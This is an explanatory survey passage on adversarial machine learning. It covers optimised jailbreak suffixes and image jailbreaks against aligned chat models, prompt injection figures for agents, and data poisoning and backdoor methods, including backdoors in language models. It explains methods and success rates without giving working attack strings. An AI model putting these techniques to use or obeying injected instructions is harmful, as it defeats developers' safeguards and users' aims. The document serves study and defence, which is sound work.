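The inference attack also worked on a model that the researchers hadn't used in the search. They traced this to the training data, in which the most effective word was the one most strongly associated with contradictions. Models trained on that data learned the same shortcut, which resembles the useful but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues found in images. Word associations explained less of the reading comprehension result, where the models mostly chose whatever phrase seemed to fit the type of question, such as a name for a "who" question.

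### Aligned chat models

By 2023 developers were training chat models to refuse harmful requests, and the existing text attacks mostly failed against them. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested two such attacks in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), allowing each to use up to 30 tokens to make a model produce a chosen toxic phrase. The better attack succeeded 84 percent of the time against GPT-2 but at most 8 percent against Vicuna, an open chat model trained to avoid such output.

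To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, Carlini and colleagues built test cases on GPT-2 that a brute-force search had already solved. The better attack solved 11 percent of them, and 31 percent when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failure against Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that the model was robust, and Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a stronger search would succeed.

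A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) confirmed this in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used gradients to search for text that, when added to a harmful request, made the model likely to begin by agreeing, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. With this goal, they did not need to measure the size of the change, since no added text should make a harmful answer acceptable. Text optimised on 25 requests to Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, got the model to make a reasonable effort to comply with 84 percent of 100 new requests.

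They also optimised texts on several open models at once and tried the same texts on commercial models whose parameters they didn't have. The table gives the percentage of 388 harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | Request alone | With one attack text | With any of several attack texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |
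| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

In the last column, a request counts as successful if at least one of the texts worked. The PaLM 2 figures also favor the attacker, because the researchers checked eight answers to each request and counted a success if any one of them complied.

Zou and colleagues suggest that the attack worked best on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna, one of the models used in the search, had learned from ChatGPT's answers. Attacks on image classifiers also transfer better when one model has learned from the other. Learning from ChatGPT can't explain the results for PaLM 2 or Claude 1. For these, the researchers point to the explanation Ilyas and colleagues gave for images, but they didn't test it. In one search, success on the commercial models rose during the first half and then declined while results on the open models were still improving, which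 suggests that the search had begun to overfit to the open models.

### Images as a way around discrete text

Many language models now accept pictures as well as text. In a common design, a vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and another component converts these into the form the language model uses for token embeddings. The converted numbers don't have to match any word, so an attacker who has the parameters can follow the gradient from the model's answer back to the pixels, and PGD works again.

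Carlini and colleagues used it on four open multimodal models and made them produce a chosen toxic phrase in every trial. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) used the same advantage to build images meant to make a model comply with many different harmful requests.

It is less clear whether such images transfer between models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested more than 40 models and found no image that worked broadly on models not used to make it. But in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025), Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues optimised one image on several models at once and reported that it transferred to unseen models.

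Altered images that only make a model misdescribe them transfer much more easily between models. In an example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues used open vision encoders to make 1,000 pictures resemble other pictures, with an L∞ budget of 16/255. They tested the altered pictures on five commercial models in August 2026. The attack succeeded 66.7 percent of the time on average, ranging from 55.7 percent on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2 percent on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

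An attempt counted as a success if another language model scored the description's similarity to a description of the target picture at 0.5 or higher, which roughly means that both had the same main subject. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports results for a threshold of 0.9, at which its own attack succeeded only 3 to 15 percent of the time on a somewhat older set of commercial models. The attacks can often change what a model identifies in the picture, but they seldom make it describe the whole target scene.

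Simple defences help only a little. Jia and colleagues tried six ways of cleaning the images, including compression and blurring filters, and the attack's average success rate on six commercial models fell from 85.5 to 68.8 percent. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that making models reason for longer was not a reliable defence either, and sometimes made the attack more effective. The attack also got unsafe pictures past content moderation.

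Images that make a model misdescribe them may transfer to other models better than jailbreak images do, because they mainly have to fool the vision encoder, while a jailbreak image also has to overcome a particular language model's refusal training.

### Adversarial inputs, jailbreaks and prompt injections

An adversarial input is any input designed to make a model behave wrongly, whoever supplies it. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are narrower categories. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by whose intentions the attack defeats.

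| Term | Who supplies the input | Whose aim it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | Anyone | Anyone relying on the model to work correctly |
| Jailbreak | The user | The developer's, such as refusing harmful requests |
| Prompt injection | A third party, often through a web page or email | The user's |

The altered panda is an adversarial input but not a jailbreak, since describing a panda breaks no rule. A jailbreak can be an optimised jumble of tokens or a story a person wrote, and its author doesn't need to hide it. Someone who plants instructions in an email may need to hide them, because the user might read the email too.

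Usage varies. OpenAI also uses the term "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override instructions that rank above the user's own. In the table's terms, this is closer to a jailbreak. Indirect prompt injection comes through outside material and matters most for agents.

### How well current models resist

Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Against one defence, the rate rose from 2 to 96 percent on the same set of agent tasks. Gradient methods were unreliable on text, so the team relied mainly on other automated searches and on a contest with more than 500 people. On a selection of the tasks, automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while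 the contestants collectively succeeded on all of them. On images, by contrast, simple programs find attacks better than people do.

Developers' own figures from 2026 show progress, but the results depend heavily on the test. OpenAI reports that in its jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic, however, found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors.

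TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the August 2026 prompt-injection figures for GPT-5.6. Direct attacks written by OpenAI's automated attacker worked on Sol about 0.05 percent of the time. Indirect attacks worked 2.94 to 3.77 percent of the time across three versions of the model. These figures are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the chance of a breach in real use.

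An attacker's chance of success depends on the number of attempts as well as the model. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attacker succeeded 17.8 percent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 percent within 200. With safeguards, the success rate within 200 attempts was 57.1 percent. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, about 25 attempts would succeed at least once 99 percent of the time, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

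Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5 did better. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which it controlled a web browser. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, compared with 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8. OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

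## Data poisoning that degrades a model or misdirects it on chosen inputs

Data poisoning can make a model worse on inputs in general (availability poisoning) or cause errors on a few chosen inputs that the attacker leaves unaltered (targeted poisoning). The dictionary attack on SpamBayes was an availability attack, and the focused attack was a targeted one.

Training data also has faults that nobody planned. Label noise means wrong labels that occur roughly at random, such as a tired worker's mistakes. Biased data misrepresents the world in a consistent way, as when nearly all the dogs in a photo collection are outdoors. Both can harm a model, but a poisoner picks each example for its effect on training, so a few poisoned examples can do more damage than many random mistakes. Backdoors are also deliberate, but unlike targeted poisoning they need a trigger.

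### An optimisation inside an optimisation

Let D be the clean training data and P the poison. The attacker's problem is to

maximise M(θ*) over all allowed P, where θ* is the θ that minimises L(θ, D ∪ P).

The second half is ordinary training, which finds the parameters θ* with the lowest loss L on the combined data. In the first half, the attacker picks the poison that maximizes M, a measure of how bad those parameters are. For availability poisoning, M is the loss on ordinary test examples. For targeted poisoning, M is high when the model gives the chosen input the attacker's wrong label. An evasion attack leaves θ fixed.

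A simple spam filter might give every message a single score and learn only a cutoff, halfway between the average legitimate score and the average spam score. If ten legitimate messages all score 2 and ten spam messages all score 8, the cutoff is 5. An attacker then adds one message that scores 13 and is labelled "legitimate". The legitimate average rises to 33/11 = 3 and the cutoff to 5.5, so a spam message that scores 5.3 now gets through. The attacker can calculate this change without training a filter, because a simple formula gives the cutoff.

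Deep networks have no such formula. A small change to a poisoned image alters the first training step, which alters the starting point for the next, and so on to the end of training. The attacker would have to trace the effect through the whole run, adjust the image slightly and start again. *MetaPoison* (2020) calls the exact problem intractable for deep networks and approximates it by looking only a few training steps ahead. Even this takes a lot of computation. *Witches' Brew* (2020), by Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, puts it at the equivalent of 8,893 passes through the training data on CIFAR-10, compared with perhaps 200 for an ordinary training run.

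### Damage across the board

Support vector machines (SVMs) are easier to attack. An SVM separates two classes with the widest margin it can, and only the examples on or near that margin determine where the boundary goes. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used the fact that the boundary usually shifts smoothly when one training example moves. Their attacker adds a single point x_c with a fixed label and solves

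maximise Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ)) over x_c,

where f is the SVM trained on the clean data plus the new point. The sum runs over a separate set of examples xₖ with labels yₖ of +1 or −1. An example adds nothing if f puts it well inside the correct side, and adds more the further it falls on the wrong side.

The attacker copies an example from one class, gives it the other class's label, and moves it a short way in the direction that most increases the sum. The attacker then updates the SVM and repeats the move until the sum stops growing.

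Biggio and colleagues tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images for each pair. In their example runs, one added image raised the error rate from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent. Flipping an image's label without altering the image did much less damage. In one run, the attack straightened the bottom of a "7" labelled "1", so that it began to look like a 1. The setting favoured the attacker, who knew all the training data, and the training set was so small that one image made up about 1 percent of it.

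Some attackers can change labels but not the examples themselves. They have to decide which labels to flip, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 labels out of 1,000. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a method by Xiao and Eckert that searches for the flips that most increase an SVM's error. Label flipping differs from label noise, even when the number of wrong labels is the same, because the attacker selects the flips to increase error.

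Availability poisoning is hard to hide because developers normally test a model before they deploy it. A rise in error from 3 to 20 percent would show up in testing, although the test wouldn't show which examples caused it. An attack that changes the answer for one input is harder to detect this way because it has almost no effect on average accuracy.

### One wrong answer

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed how to cause such an error without mislabelling anything. Suppose the attacker wants a network to label a particular photograph of a fish, the target t, as a dog. The attacker takes an ordinary dog photograph b and computes a poisoned image

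p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

Here f(x) is the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer, usually called the image's features. The first term makes the poison's features match those of the fish, the second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, and the constant β sets the balance between them. A person who checks the poison sees a dog and labels it "dog". To fit that label, training moves the boundary between the classes so that the poison's features fall on the dog side. The fish photograph falls on that side too, because its features match the poison's.

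This "feature collision" works best in transfer learning, where a developer retrains only the final layer of a network that someone else has trained. Shafahi and colleagues ran 1,099 trials with a dog-and-fish classifier, each with a different target and one poisoned image among 1,801 training images. The attack succeeded in every trial, and average accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The setting was unusually easy because the final layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training images, so it could fit every image.

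A single poison failed when training updated the whole network. The earlier layers changed until the poison's features looked like a dog's again, while the target's features stayed where they were. To prevent this, the researchers used 50 poisons made from different photographs and blended a copy of the target into each at 30 percent opacity. About 60 percent of these attacks made a small network label a chosen bird as a dog.

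Geiping and colleagues found a method that works on large networks trained from scratch. If the attacker could add the target to the training data with the wrong label, training would teach the error directly, but anyone who looked at the image would notice. Gradient matching gets a similar effect from correctly labelled images. Let g_t be the gradient of the loss on the target with the wrong label, taken with respect to the network's parameters. Let g_p be the sum of the gradients for the poisoned images with their correct labels. The attacker changes the poisoned images to minimise

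1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way. In a model with two parameters, gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. When the gradients are this closely aligned, a small training step that lowers the loss on the poisons also moves the network towards the wrong answer on the target. The attacker computes all this on one already trained network and relies on the gradients also matching in the new network that the victim trains.

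On ImageNet, the attack altered 0.05 percent of the training images, changing each pixel by no more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Networks newly trained on the altered dataset gave the target the attacker's label 80 percent of the time. Preparing the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor, while MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days. The attack was also tested against Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains models on customers' data, and the trained model ranked the wrong label first in one run out of five. That test allowed twice as many poisoned images and changes four times as large.

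### The same attacks under equal conditions

These success rates come from different networks, image collections and limits on the attacker. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, reproduced several of the original tests and then ran the attacks under common rules. They chose targets at random, limited changes to 8 brightness steps per pixel, and poisoned 1 percent of the training images. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on CIFAR-10. "Known network" means the attacker had the feature-extracting layers the victim used.

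| Attack | Original type of test | Transfer learning, known network | Transfer learning, unknown network | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye polytope | not reproduced | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Gradient matching | not reproduced | not tested | not tested | 26 |

The polytope attacks surround the target with several poisons in feature space instead of placing each poison on top of it.

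Small changes in the set-up made feature collision much less successful. Developers routinely flip and crop training images at random, and this alone cut the attack's success rate from 92 to 51 percent. When the target was a mirror image of the one the attacker had planned for, the rate was 7 percent. An attack meant to hide one particular car from a camera would therefore be unreliable, because no two images of the car would be exactly alike. Some "clean-label" poison images were also too distorted to pass as clean, including one of a cat that was no longer recognisable.

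Gradient matching worked best when models were trained from scratch, partly because it simulates random flips and crops while preparing the poison. Geiping and colleagues later raised its average success rate on the same test to about 41 percent by preparing the poison on six networks of three designs. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) argues that poisoning remains a threat despite the comparison's results, since some attacks still work in many settings and stronger ones may follow.

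### Nightshade

Artists have used targeted poisoning against companies that train image generators on their work without permission. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) is based on the observation that a generator may train on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures but on relatively few of any one thing. In a collection of 600 million pictures, more than 92 percent of the concepts they counted each appeared in fewer than 240,000 captions.

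Nightshade is a form of feature collision. To make a generator draw cats when users ask for dogs, the attacker collects captioned photographs of dogs and has an open model generate typical pictures of cats. Nightshade then alters each dog photograph so that its features match those of a cat picture, though it still looks like a dog and fits its caption. A generator that trains on enough of these photographs learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of cats. The attack targets a concept instead of a single input, and it works without changing users' prompts.

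The researchers poisoned four generators, including Stable Diffusion XL, and measured an attack's success rate as the share of generated pictures that a classifier assigned to a concept other than the one requested. The rate was 70 to 80 percent with 50 poisoned pictures and above 84 percent with 200. A simpler attack, which paired cat pictures with dog captions, needed about 750 pictures to reach 85 percent. The damage also spread to related words. With 200 poisoned pictures, the success rate was 94 percent for the closest concepts, such as "puppy" when the target was "dog".

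These counts depend on how much clean data the generator trains on. Three of the generators were already trained, and the researchers updated them with only 100,000 new pictures. In a model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed stayed at about 2 percent of the number of clean pictures of the concept and related concepts. In the collection of 600 million, "dragon" and its related concepts account for about 624,000 pictures. If the same ratio held at that scale, poisoning "dragon" would take roughly 12,500 pictures, not 100.

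Attacking many concepts at once had the effect of availability poisoning, which degrades a model's general performance. With 250 concepts poisoned, Stable Diffusion XL produced visibly worse images even for unrelated prompts, but this took 25,000 poisoned images.

Shan and colleagues released Nightshade as a free program to make it expensive for companies to ignore artists' opt-outs. People downloaded it 250,000 times in five days. Shan and colleagues tested several defences against it, including removing pictures with unusually high loss and writing new captions automatically, and none cut the attack's success rate by more than 6 percentage points. They also argued that a good detector would still serve artists, because a company that discarded every poisoned picture would be leaving protected work out of its training data.

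Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, undermined that argument with a tool that removes the protection from pictures, so that a company can train on them. As *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, LightShed trains a network to reconstruct the pattern that a protection program has added to a picture, uses that pattern to decide whether the picture is protected, and subtracts it. This works because the patterns are more regular than the pictures themselves. According to TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness*, LightShed detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98 percent accuracy and removed the protection.

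LightShed has to learn what a protection looks like, and it failed to remove Mist, a tool meant to stop people from copying an artist's style. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) shows that a company may not need a special tool, because general image models such as GPT-4o can also strip protections. People who compared the results found GPT-4o's pictures less noisy than LightShed's in every case. Nightshade may still affect a company that doesn't clean its data, but artists can't rely on it to keep their work out of training.

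### Removing suspicious examples

The simplest defence, often called data sanitisation, is to discard unusual examples before training. Suppose the filter with the single cutoff drops any training message that scores more than 4 away from its class average. This removes the poisoned message that scored 13. If the defender knew that the true legitimate average was 2, poisoned messages could score at most 6, but ten of them at 6 would still raise the cutoff from 5 to 6.

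In practice the defender computes the average from data that already contains the poison. Ten poisons that score 10 pull the legitimate average up to 6. Each poison is then exactly 4 away from that average, so the defender keeps them all, and the cutoff rises to 7.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured both cases on SVMs. They used two image tasks, telling the digits 1 and 7 apart and telling dogs from fish. When the defender knew the true class averages, none of their attacks could raise the error above 4 percent on either task, even with poison equal to 30 percent of the clean data. When the defender had to estimate the averages from the poisoned data, the same amount of poison raised the digit error to 40 percent, though the defence still held at 5 percent poison or less.

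Text was harder to protect. On film reviews, adding 3 percent poisoned data raised the error from 12 to 23 percent, even though the defender knew the true averages. Reviews contain many words that have little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film, so an attacker has more ways to build a damaging example that looks normal.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to get past five such defences. One of the five discards examples that are far from their nearest neighbours, so the attacker places several poisoned examples close together to make them one another's neighbours. For defences that are less sensitive to a few points, the attacker optimises the poison under the constraint that it passes the defender's rules. With 3 percent poison, these attacks raised an SVM's error from 3 to 24 percent on Enron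 email and from 12 to 29 percent on film reviews. The older attacks tested in the paper all failed against the same defences, so tests without adaptive attacks would have made these defences look much safer than they were.

Outlier removal does no better against gradient matching, whose poisons have much the same features as clean images. Geiping and colleagues found one defence that helped, differentially private training, which limits each example's influence and adds noise to the gradients. Getting the attack's success rate below 15 percent on CIFAR-10 lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

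### Guarantees by majority vote

Another approach is to limit how much each training example can affect the model, since some poison will get through. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k parts and trains one classifier on each. A fixed calculation on each example, such as the sum of its pixel values, determines which part it goes into, so adding one example never moves the others. The k classifiers then vote on how to classify an image. Inserting or deleting one training example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

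Suppose 50 classifiers vote on a photograph, with 32 for "cat", 14 for "dog" and 4 for other animals. In the worst case, each poisoned example turns a vote for "cat" into a vote for "dog", which narrows the gap by two. Nine poisons give 23 votes each, and the rule for ties picks the class that comes first in a fixed list. If that is "cat", the answer survives nine poisons, and a tenth could change it to "dog". If "dog" comes first, the answer survives only eight. In general, the number of inserted or deleted examples that an answer is sure to survive is

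(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down,

with one extra vote for the runner-up if it would win a tie. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may land in a different part. The photograph that survives nine insertions is therefore sure to survive only four alterations.

The guarantee holds however the attacker designs the poison, but it lowers accuracy because each classifier is trained on so little data. The table shows the number of insertions or deletions for which at least half of test images are both classified correctly and covered by the guarantee.

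| Images | Training examples | Classifiers | Accuracy without poison | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Road signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

With more classifiers, an attacker has more votes to overturn, but on CIFAR-10 each classifier became so inaccurate that the typical winning margin shrank. Nine images are far fewer than the 500 that attackers could poison in the comparison by Schwarzschild and colleagues. The method does much better if the attacker can only flip labels, because every classifier can then learn features from all the images and needs only its own share of the labels. With 1,000 classifiers, it tolerated 392 flipped labels on CIFAR-10 at 89 percent accuracy.

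Finite Aggregation, the method in the 2022 paper on certified defences, improves the guarantees by assigning each example to several classifiers in a planned way. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, no method can tolerate more than N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor. If this is right, splitting and voting is already close to optimal, provided the individual classifiers learn from as few examples as possible. Larger guarantees would then require either more clean data or models that need less data for each task.

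## Backdoors: behaviour that appears only with a trigger

Targeted poisoning changes a model's answer on inputs the attacker picked before training. A backdoor gives the attacker more freedom because any input that contains the trigger should get the attacker's answer, including inputs created after training.

### Two conditions and three measures

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, define a backdoored model f as one that performs two tasks:

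f(x) = y for inputs x without the trigger,

f(x*) = y* for inputs x* with the trigger,

where y is the correct answer and y* is the attacker's. Real models meet these conditions only approximately, so researchers measure how close they come. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, used three measures for a language model that switched from English to German when it saw a trigger:

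- **Clean accuracy** is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of inputs with the trigger on which it does what the attacker wants.
- **Near-trigger accuracy** is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which it still behaves normally.

A backdoor can score well on the first two and badly on the third. For example, if the intended trigger is a yellow square but any bright patch activates the backdoor, ordinary users will soon set it off by accident.

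Success rates also depend on which inputs researchers count. If the attacker's target label is "bird", a bird photograph containing the trigger gets that label even without a backdoor. With ten equally common classes, a clean model would therefore appear to have an attack success rate of about 10 percent. Some researchers avoid this by leaving out inputs that already belong to the target class.

### BadNets

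In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network or downloads a trained one. The customer checks the network on private test images and accepts it if it is accurate enough. A dishonest trainer can change the training data and procedure at will but must deliver a network of the agreed design that passes this check.

The first experiment used handwritten digits. The researchers copied some training images, brightened a single pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, and gave the copies wrong labels. In one version, they labelled each altered digit as the next one up. The resulting network's error rate on clean images was 0.48 percent, slightly lower than the 0.50 percent of a network trained without the altered copies, and it gave images with the trigger the attacker's label more than 99 percent of the time.

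The second experiment used photographs of American road signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The trigger was a picture on the sign, the size of a sticky note, and the attacker wanted the network to classify stop signs with the trigger as speed limit signs. The table gives percentages.

| Trigger | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
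|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0 | 88.3 | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

In the network backdoored with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 12 percentage points. The average accuracy did not show this drop, but a customer might have noticed it by checking each class separately. Gu and colleagues also put a real yellow sticky note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled their photograph of it "speed limit" with 95 percent confidence.

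They then tested whether the backdoor would survive transfer learning, with the customer retraining only the final layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The resulting network was 74.9 percent accurate on clean signs and 61.6 percent accurate on triggered ones. A network that started from an American one without the backdoor scored 72.7 and 70.2 percent, so most of the drop came from the backdoor. It survived because some neurons in the layers that the customer kept were active only when the trigger was present. Multiplying these neurons' input weights by 20 lowered accuracy to 45.1 percent on triggered signs and 68.3 percent on clean ones. This backdoor was weaker than the original, however, since the test required only a wrong answer, not a particular one.

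### A few dozen photographs

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker with much less control, who could add a few labelled examples to the training data but knew nothing about the model or the rest of the data. They targeted a face-recognition system trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

In the simplest attack, the trigger is one person's photograph. The attacker adds five slightly noisy copies of it to the training data, labelled with someone else's name. In all ten trials, the system gave that name to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies. This is close to targeted poisoning, because it works only on images nearly identical to one chosen in advance.

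A trigger that works on anyone's face needed more examples. The attack succeeded about 90 percent of the time with 57 training images of people wearing a particular pair of purple sunglasses, which the researchers had added digitally. The success rate still exceeded 90 percent when the sunglasses in the training images were only 20 percent opaque and hard to notice, as long as the attacker used fully visible ones later. Black-framed glasses, which cover less of the face, needed about ten times as many images. In an early test of near-miss triggers, other glasses never set off the backdoor.

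Fifty-seven images in 600,000 is about one in 10,000, but the attacker had more influence than that fraction suggests. Training drew the same number of images for each person in every round, so the poisoned images were diluted only by genuine images of the target person. For a person with the average of about 470 images, 57 poisoned ones would make up roughly a tenth of the new total.

### Why training picks up the trigger

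The rare-word backdoor in the first section's email filter shows why a model learns the trigger. The filter's weights are 1.5 for "prize" and −2 for "meeting", b is −0.5, and the rare word's weight starts at zero. The attacker adds a spam message that contains "prize" twice and the rare word once, and labels it "legitimate". The filter gives this message a spam probability of 0.92, so a training step of size 0.5 lowers the rare word's weight by 0.46.

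The same step lowers the weight of "prize", but genuine spam in the training set raises it again. No clean message contains the rare word, so clean messages do not raise its weight. Further training on poisoned messages keeps lowering it, and once it falls below −2.5, adding the rare word is enough to get this kind of spam through. The neurons that Gu and colleagues found play much the same role in a deep network.

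Now suppose the attacker can't mislabel anything and adds the rare word to a legitimate message that mentions one meeting. The filter already gives this message a spam probability of only 0.08, so the same step lowers the rare word's weight by 0.04. The filter learns little about the trigger because it can classify the message correctly without it.

### Clean-label backdoors

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) ran into this problem on CIFAR-10 in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. With wrong labels, 75 poisoned images out of 50,000 were enough for a very effective backdoor. When they put the trigger only on correctly labelled images of the target class, the attack mostly failed. Even with a quarter of that class's images poisoned, the success rate passed 50 percent for only one of the ten classes.

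Wrong labels are easy to spot, though. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to find the training images whose labels fitted worst. About 20 of the 100 poisoned images were among the worst 300, and anyone looking at those 20 could see that their labels were wrong.

Turner and colleagues made correctly labelled images harder to classify. They altered each image with PGD to mislead a separate network, while keeping it recognisable to a person, and then added the trigger. The network being trained could no longer rely on the object in the picture, so it relied on the trigger. With 75 of these images, the success rate was above 50 percent for half of the classes. When they removed the trigger from the poisoned images during training, the loss on those images stayed high, which shows that the network was using the trigger to classify them.

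This method has limits. When the researchers poisoned every image of the target class, the network relied on the trigger so completely that it misclassified all clean images of that class. Random flips and crops during training also defeated a trigger in one corner, until the researchers copied it into all four. A much fainter version of the four-corner trigger needed at least 300 poisoned images to work. But switching to the full-strength trigger after training raised the success rate to nearly 100 percent wherever the faint one had worked more than 20 percent of the time.

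The trigger doesn't have to appear in the training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a method by Saha and colleagues that alters images of the target class so that their features resemble those of images that contain the trigger. This is a form of feature collision. A person checking the data sees neither a wrong label nor a trigger.

### Objects and natural features as triggers

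An attacker who can't edit the image that a camera sends to the model has little use for a pixel pattern. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) tested seven ordinary objects as triggers, using 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers. On one face-recognition network, six of the objects, including sunglasses, a bandana and stickers, worked at least 98 percent of the time. Clip-on earrings worked only 69 percent of the time and also lowered accuracy on clean photographs.

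The earrings did badly because people wear them away from the middle of the face, which face-recognition networks rely on most. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings there, the success rate rose to 99 percent. Moving the sunglasses off the face lowered their success rate from 99 to 81 percent. These attacks also needed far more poison than Chen and colleagues' did, between 15 and 25 percent of a small training set. But the attacker may not need to photograph anyone wearing the object, because training on digitally added sunglasses worked about as well.

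A semantic trigger is a feature that some ordinary inputs already have, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the input or the scene. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made a network classify cars as birds if the cars were green, had racing stripes or stood in front of a striped wall. They give the example of an attacker who wants self-driving cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. With adversarial examples, the attacker would have to alter hundreds of billboards, but a backdoor would work without changes to any of them.

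Immediately after the attack, the network gave the attacker's label almost 100 percent of the time. The test was narrow, though, because it used rotated and cropped versions of only three images for each trigger. The researchers planted these backdoors by submitting altered model updates, but poisoned data alone failed when the attacker took part in only one round of training.

A semantic trigger has to be rare. If a tenth of all cars were green, a backdoor that made the model classify green cars as birds would visibly lower its accuracy. Attackers may have trouble finding enough training images with a rare feature, but image-editing models now make such images easier to produce. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses an image-editing model to add triggers such as black sunglasses to existing photographs, so that the triggers look like part of the scene.

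### Backdoors in language models

Words work well as semantic triggers because users may type them without any help from the attacker. For example, an attacker could use a person's name as the trigger, so that the model treats every review mentioning that person as positive.

The obvious way to plant such a backdoor is to add training texts that contain the name and have the wrong label, but a defender who suspects the name can search for it. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2021) avoided this by creating poisoned sentences that contained none of the trigger's words. They simulated a training step to see how each sentence would change the model's response to the trigger phrase, then replaced words in the sentence to strengthen the effect. Fifty such sentences in a sentiment classifier's training set were enough to make it frequently label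 text containing the phrase as positive.

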